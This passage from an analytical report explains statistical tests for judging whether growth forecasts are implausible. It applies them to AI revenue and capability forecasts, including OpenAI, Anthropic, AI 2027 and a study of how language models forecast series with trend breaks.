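The 2002 working paper of *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* requires only that, without a break, the series behaves the same way throughout and that a long enough record reveals how it behaves, so the distribution need not be normal. Growth rates meet these conditions if the series is a random walk with constant drift, but the level of a growing series does not, because it keeps rising. In *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests*, Andrews and Kim (2003) extended the method to relationships between variables with trends and used it to examine whether the link between interest rates in different countries broke down in the 1997 Asian financial crisis.

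The test can miss a real break however long the earlier record is, because extra old data do not add new observations. The analyst also has to specify in advance where the new regime might begin. The help page for one software version, Quantargo's *Univariate Andrews Test for End-of-Sample Structural Change*, lists that date as a required input. Choosing it after seeing a jump in the data brings back the problem of searching.

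Most AI series are too short for the test. By early March 2026, three frontier models had come out since TasteVal's break. The six earlier models contain only four runs of three consecutive models, so the p-value could only have been 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The third new model, GPT-5.4, also scored lower than GPT-5.2. An analyst at that time would have had little reason to announce the break, which is now clear in the full data. OpenAI's two yearly growth rates are too few for any test.

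### How much old data to keep

Including some data from before a break can still improve forecasts, as the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann found when they studied how much past data to use. The older data bias the estimated drift but also make it less noisy.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the drift changed by d, and the analyst has v growth rates from after the break and adds w from before it. If K is the volatility, the average of all v + w growth rates has an expected squared error of

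[d × w ÷ (v + w)]² + K² ÷ (v + w)

The first term is the bias, which grows as the old data take up more of the window. The second is the noise, which shrinks as the window gets longer. Using all w old growth rates is better than using none if

d < K × √(1/v + 1/w)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two periods' average growth, so old data help when the true change is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. The next table gives the typical error in the estimated drift when the volatility is 0.30 and two years have passed since the break.

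| Old growth rates kept | Drift changed by 0.10 | Drift changed by 0.30 | Drift changed by 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Keeping all eight old growth rates nearly halves the error if the change is small, but more than doubles it if the change is large. The analyst does not know d, and estimating it from two new growth rates and eight old ones gives a standard error of 0.24, so the analyst can hardly tell whether the first or second column applies. Averaging the forecasts from several windows is a reasonable compromise when no single window is clearly right.

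### Allowing for breaks still to come

A series that has changed pace once may do so again before the forecast date. Choosing the best window improves the estimate of today's drift but does not account for this risk. Pesaran, Timmermann and Davide Pettenuzzo developed a method that also simulates future breaks. It uses past breaks to estimate how often they occur and how much the parameters tend to change. Each simulated path can then break at random and take a new drift from a range based on past regimes.

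The effect on the band can be large. Take the invented series from the start, with a drift of 0.30 and a volatility of 0.10, and suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the drift changes permanently, by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.20. A change in the first year affects every later year's growth, so its effect builds up. After T years the variance is

0.10² × T + 0.1 × 0.20² × (1² + 2² + … + T²)

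In the model that allows breaks, the standard deviation of the outcome after three years is 0.29, compared with 0.17 under constant drift. After ten years it is 1.28 compared with 0.32, so the distribution is four times as wide on a log scale. A forecast that looks implausible under constant drift may therefore be unremarkable in a model that allows breaks.

For AI, an analyst would mostly have to guess how often future breaks will happen and how large they will be. The Capabilities Index has one fairly well-supported break in four years, which is too few to estimate how often breaks happen or how much their sizes vary. The analyst could borrow those numbers from other technologies, but this raises the same doubts as borrowing their volatility. If the guess were wide enough, no forecast would fall outside the band and the test would be useless.

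Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs more accurately with longer windows, which is the best evidence against worrying too much about breaks in trend. The results were similar for windows of up to 35 growth rates, although only five technologies had records that long. They judged that breaks are not large or common enough to "over-ride our ability to forecast".

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors grew about as fast as they would under a constant drift, at horizons of up to 20 years. When the drift keeps changing, squared errors can grow faster than the square of the horizon, as they do in the formula above. Their result is another good reason to start from a long window for technology costs. It is a weaker reason to do so for AI capability, where several measures have sped up within the past three years, and for the revenue of a single company, which can lose its market to a competitor.

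### When language models make the forecast

Analysts increasingly ask AI systems for forecasts, but these systems are weak at handling a possible change of regime. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) tested about 30 language models by giving them the early part of a series and asking for five percentiles of its later values, from the 10th to the 90th. It scored each forecast by how far the whole distribution lay from the outcome, then compared the scores with the models' positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

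In one experiment, Merrill and colleagues had models forecast 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 time steps of the rising phase as unlabeled numbers. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the series instead grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The problem therefore comes from accelerating growth followed by a crash, not from the crash alone.

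The stronger models detected the exponential pattern and moved their 90th percentile up to follow it, but left their 10th percentile about where weaker models put it. When growth stopped, the upper part of their distribution was far above the outcome. In forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

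Similar results appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the crash and twelve episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend broke, which makes extrapolation look worse than it usually is. Their fairest test used 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, included whether or not the outbreak was severe. More capable models did better two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64, and worse 20 weeks ahead, with a correlation of −0.41. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such reversal.

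Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the subject helped in some cases, and for COVID-19 it made the more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones again. More capable models also no longer looked worse when Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether the outcome would pass a set threshold, because a forecast slightly too high and one a million times too high can get the same score. A language model's record on yes-or-no questions therefore helps little in judging whether to trust the top of its band for a fast-growing series.

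## What happened to forecasts that looked implausible

When a test flags a forecast as implausible, either the forecast or the null model could be wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion for the year, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025). That meant growth of 243% in a year, while US companies with sales of $2–5 billion have averaged 7% a year over five-year periods. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that OpenAI beat its target, with revenue of $13 billion.

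That forecast looked extremely optimistic compared with other companies' growth, but not compared with OpenAI's own, since its revenue had grown 3.7-fold the year before. The forecast also required only nine more months of growth at roughly the existing pace, because OpenAI's run rate had already reached about $8 billion by March 2025.

The larger forecasts come due between 2027 and 2030.

| Forecast | Company's own past | Other companies | Money and hardware | Result so far |
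|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: leading company earns $140 billion in 2027 | Near OpenAI's trend | No US precedent | Chips and spending roughly on course | Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| FutureSearch, May 2025: OpenAI run rate of $11–70 billion in mid-2027 (80% interval) | Trend is above the interval | Even the median needs rare growth | No test | Almost $50 billion in September 2026 |
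| OpenAI, autumn 2025: about $30 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2028 | Below trend, but inside the 95% band | No US precedent | Feasible | About $34 billion likely in 2026 |
| Oracle, 2025: cloud revenue of $166 billion in the year to May 2030 | No test | No precedent among companies of similar size | Needs large new data centres | Not yet due |

The table omits models in which growth speeds up or levels off, because an analyst could make any of these forecasts look plausible or implausible by choosing which to assume.

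### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. This is close to the 3.2-fold yearly trend that Epoch AI had estimated in 2025. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, and by September 2026 the run rate was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

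These figures are consistent with one another, but they imply uneven growth. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter equals an average annual run rate of $40 billion. If the rate was about $40 billion in August and $50 billion in September, it must have been about $30 billion in July, not far above the second quarter's average of $27 billion. The Information describes the third quarter as a rebound from a period of slower growth. An analyst estimating the trend in June would have found a much lower growth rate than one estimating it in September.

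OpenAI is likely to beat its autumn 2025 plan for $30 billion of revenue in 2026. It started the year with a run rate of $20 billion, so its first-quarter revenue should have been at least $5 billion. The next two quarters bring the total to about $22 billion. If the fourth quarter only matched September's pace, revenue for the year would be about $34 billion.

Anthropic grew much faster. You and Bye put its run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and, reportedly, $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The company's share prospectus supports the last figure, with third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But quarterly growth has fallen from 144% to 47%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Over a year, the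 first rate would multiply revenue by about 36 and the second by 4.6.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already grown past the 95% band of the normal distribution that Mauboussin and Callahan used to measure how extreme OpenAI's projection was. Only a large fall in revenue could bring either company back inside it. For OpenAI, the band ended at $12.6 billion in 2029, which is growth of 28% a year from 2024. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $34 billion in 2026 and then stops growing, its average growth over those five years will still be 56% a year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). If its fourth quarter matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and with no further growth its five-year average would be 61% a year.

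That is strong evidence against using this null model for leading AI companies. But OpenAI could still miss the forecast that the model flagged as implausible, which was $145 billion in revenue in 2029. Reaching it would require another three years of growth at about 62% a year. Among companies that started with sales above $25 billion, fewer than one in a hundred grew by even 25% a year over five years.

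### How accounting changes the comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through one of these providers. Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules.

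The size of the correction depends on which company's figures the analyst converts. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of its sales through them, and that these sales made up half its revenue in 2025. Subtracting those payments would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. Converting OpenAI's run rate to Anthropic's method raised it by about 40%.

The difference matters less for each company's growth rate, as long as its accounting method and the share of its sales made through partners stay the same. It matters more when an analyst ranks the companies by size, or compares a forecast made on one basis with revenue reported on the other.

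### The revenue line in *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* appeared, one critic called its revenue forecast implausible because the scenario's leading company earns $140 billion in 2027, while OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The critic also argued that large companies buy software slowly, and that a big contract often takes longer to close than the leading company's three-to-nine-month lead over its rivals.

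A defender of the forecast replied that it described the faster end of what the authors expected, and agreed that $140 billion would be a poor median forecast. The leading company also did not have to be OpenAI. These points affect how to test the number, because an analyst should expect a fast scenario to lie well above the null model's median. A flag would be a problem only if the authors had presented the scenario as their central forecast or the band excluded outcomes they considered reasonably likely.

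FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write parts of *AI 2027*, worked out how OpenAI could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) projects that consumer sales will rise from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion and business sales from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. Sales of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, account for most of the growth, rising from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion. FutureSearch concluded that OpenAI could reach $100 billion only with a huge new business in agents.

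Agents have since become a large business, but Anthropic has gained more from them than OpenAI. To reach $140 billion in revenue in 2027, Anthropic would have to grow by about 22% a quarter from its third-quarter level, less than half its latest rate. OpenAI would have to grow by about 40% a quarter, and its latest rate was almost 50%. The forecast therefore looks much less extreme than in 2025, although it could still fail if growth slowed sharply.

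Anthropic's customer figures also weaken the argument that large companies would buy too slowly. Financial Express reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, so much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had.

### FutureSearch's interval for OpenAI

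In May 2025, FutureSearch also published its own, much lower central forecast for OpenAI of a $39 billion run rate by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. At the time, OpenAI's revenue was growing about 3-fold a year from a base of $8 billion, which would have taken it to about $95 billion by the forecast date. FutureSearch therefore expected growth to slow, and even the top of its interval was below that trend.

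In the scenario at the low end of the interval, competition from Microsoft, departing staff and a shortage of data centres would make revenue peak in 2026 and then fall. The high end required agents that could replace workers in customer service, software engineering and research.

OpenAI's revenue passed the median of FutureSearch's mid-2027 forecast by August or September 2026, at least nine months early. Revenue was $50 billion in September, and it would stay within the forecast's interval only if growth slowed to less than about 57% a year. If revenue grew 3.2-fold a year, it would reach about $120 billion by mid-2027, far above the top of the interval. FutureSearch has since replaced the forecast with a newer one.

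The median may have been low partly because FutureSearch's median scenario had agents bringing in only $3.7 billion by mid-2027 and included no AI software engineers. You and Bye suggest that coding agents drove much of the growth in 2026.

Even a miss would be weak evidence of how reliable FutureSearch's intervals are. Perfectly calibrated 80% intervals miss one outcome in five on average, and checking whether FutureSearch's intervals do the same requires many forecasts.

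### A single jump or a lasting pace

You and Bye combine the two companies' revenue, which removes the effect of customers moving from one to the other. Combined run rates grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. They then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, equivalent to 7.5-fold growth a year.

You and Bye describe two ways to interpret the acceleration. One is that coding agents became good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025 and caused a temporary jump, much as ChatGPT had. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but its growth slowed to 3-fold in 2024. If this interpretation is right, growth should slow again as the market for coding agents fills up.

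Under the other interpretation, AI is not following the usual path of a maturing industry. Each improvement in capability could open a new market before the last one is full, so growth could stay fast as long as the technology keeps improving. You and Bye do not choose between the two interpretations, but they say the answer depends partly on how much revenue comes from better AI and how much from more people adopting existing AI, since adoption usually slows after a few years.

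They also saw signs that growth was slowing during 2026. Combined run rates nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but took around four months to double again. They warn against taking these calculations literally because the dates and figures are uncertain.

Third-quarter results also suggest that the temporary jump in growth is over. The two companies' combined revenue rose from about $18.3 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 48%. At that rate, revenue would grow 4.8-fold in a year, well below the 7.5-fold pace of early 2026 but about the same as in 2025. One quarter is too short to show whether growth will continue to slow.

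Costs could also affect the longer forecasts. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to the high price of computing power bought on short contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Both companies can keep growing at a loss only as long as investors or lenders cover the losses.

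### Forecasts of capability and compute

Among capability forecasts, the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons now looks doubtful. The curve closely fitted the latest models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes. It had already passed half its ceiling when that model came out, so the ceiling could not be much above twice that horizon, or 5.4 hours.

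About seven months later, METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, twice the ceiling. This is good evidence against the curve, but it is not conclusive, because METR does not consider the estimate robust and its interval begins at 5 hours. Steady exponential growth fits the result better. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, doubling every 196 days would have given 5.7 hours, and doubling every 131 days would have given 8.3 hours. Both are inside the interval, so we cannot tell from this one result which pace is right.

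The 2022 simulation by Besiroglu and his co-authors forecast too little compute, while Dean forecast too much for the largest training run of early 2026. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at 5-fold growth a year would have given about a third of Dean's figure, so a forecaster who trusted that trend would have had reason to doubt Dean's forecast and would have been closer to the truth.

### How much a flag should change a belief

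Analysts calculate a p-value by assuming that the null model is right. To find how likely the forecast is to come true, they also have to consider that the model may be wrong.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the null model describes a company correctly. The model gives a revenue forecast a 0.1% chance of coming true. If the model is wrong, the analyst thinks the chance is 30%. The overall probability is

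0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.061

The forecast has about a 6% chance of coming true, although its p-value is 0.001. Nearly all of that 6% comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The probability would still be about 6% if the p-value were 10⁻²¹, like the one calculated for OpenAI's projection using a normal distribution. Once a p-value is very small, the analyst learns more from checking the model than from an even smaller p-value.

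Bayes' rule then shows how the result should change the analyst's trust in the model. If the forecast comes true, the probability that the model was right becomes

(0.80 × 0.001) ÷ 0.061 = 0.013

The table repeats the calculation for different levels of initial trust.

| Initial trust in the model | Chance the forecast comes true | Trust if it comes true | Trust if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 6% | 96% |
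| 80% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 85% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.3% | 59% |

When a model flags a forecast as implausible, that counts against the forecast in proportion to how much the analyst trusts the model. That trust should fall sharply if the forecast comes true anyway, but rise only slightly if it fails, because failure was likely whether or not the model was right.

The analyst's beliefs can also change a lot before the final date. Suppose the company meets its first-year target, which the forecast requires. The analyst had given this a 1% chance if the model was right and 50% if it was wrong. If the analyst started with 80% trust in the model, that trust falls to 7%, and the chance that the whole forecast comes true rises from 6% to 56%.

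These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The 30% matters most, because it requires a judgement about what would happen if the null model were wrong. For OpenAI, that judgement might come from its own trend or its data centre plans. An analyst without an alternative model can calculate a p-value but not the probability that the forecast will come true.

### Which forecasts get tested

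Analysts mostly test extreme growth forecasts, which tend to be too extreme. Suppose companies' true prospects and forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of 0.30 in log growth. On average, half of the gap between a high forecast and the typical company is then error, so a forecast 1.0 above average would be followed by a result only 0.5 above average. Some forecasts flagged as implausible will therefore fail because analysts picked the highest ones, even if the null model is poor.

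The record of successes has the opposite bias, because OpenAI and Anthropic attract attention for growing so fast. Every other company devoted mainly to developing AI models had a run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. A fair record would also include the forecasts made by these other companies and their investors. Judging the null model only by the two leaders makes extreme forecasts look more reliable than they are.

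Testing many forecasts also produces false flags. Imagine 20 independent series that all follow the null model exactly, and forecasters who somehow know every outcome in advance. Each of their perfect forecasts still has a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% band. The probability that the test flags at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

To bring this down to 5%, the analyst could use a band of about 99.75% for each series. For a normal distribution, that band extends 3.0 standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 1.96. The wider band raises fewer false alarms but misses more forecasts that are badly wrong.

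AI forecasts are not independent, so false flags are more likely to occur together. For example, FutureSearch notes that OpenAI agreed a $300 billion data-centre partnership with Oracle. Both companies may miss their forecasts if demand for AI is disappointing, or meet them if it is unexpectedly strong. Flags on both forecasts are therefore weaker evidence than flags on the forecasts of two unrelated companies.

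### When passing the test means little

For growth forecasts, a test's statistical power is the chance that it flags a forecast that is wrong by a given amount. A test with low power passes both good and bad forecasts, as the very wide band from OpenAI's two growth rates does.

The next table shows the power of Farmer and Lafond's formula in an invented case. The series follows a random walk with independent shocks and a volatility of 0.30, and the analyst has to estimate both the drift and the volatility. The forecast is for three years ahead and exceeds the true median by the amount shown.

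| Past growth rates | Forecast 3 times too high | Forecast 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | flagged 9% of the time | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | 31% | 99% |

With two growth rates, the test misses even a tenfold error about five times out of six. With ten growth rates, it almost always detects a tenfold error but still misses most threefold errors.

Bayes' rule also shows how much a pass should raise an analyst's confidence in a forecast. Suppose the analyst thinks the forecast is equally likely to be right (equal to the true median) or 10 times too high. If the test uses two past growth rates, the right forecast passes 96% of the time and the wrong one 83% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the forecast is right from 50% to only 54%. With ten growth rates, a pass would raise it to about 99%.
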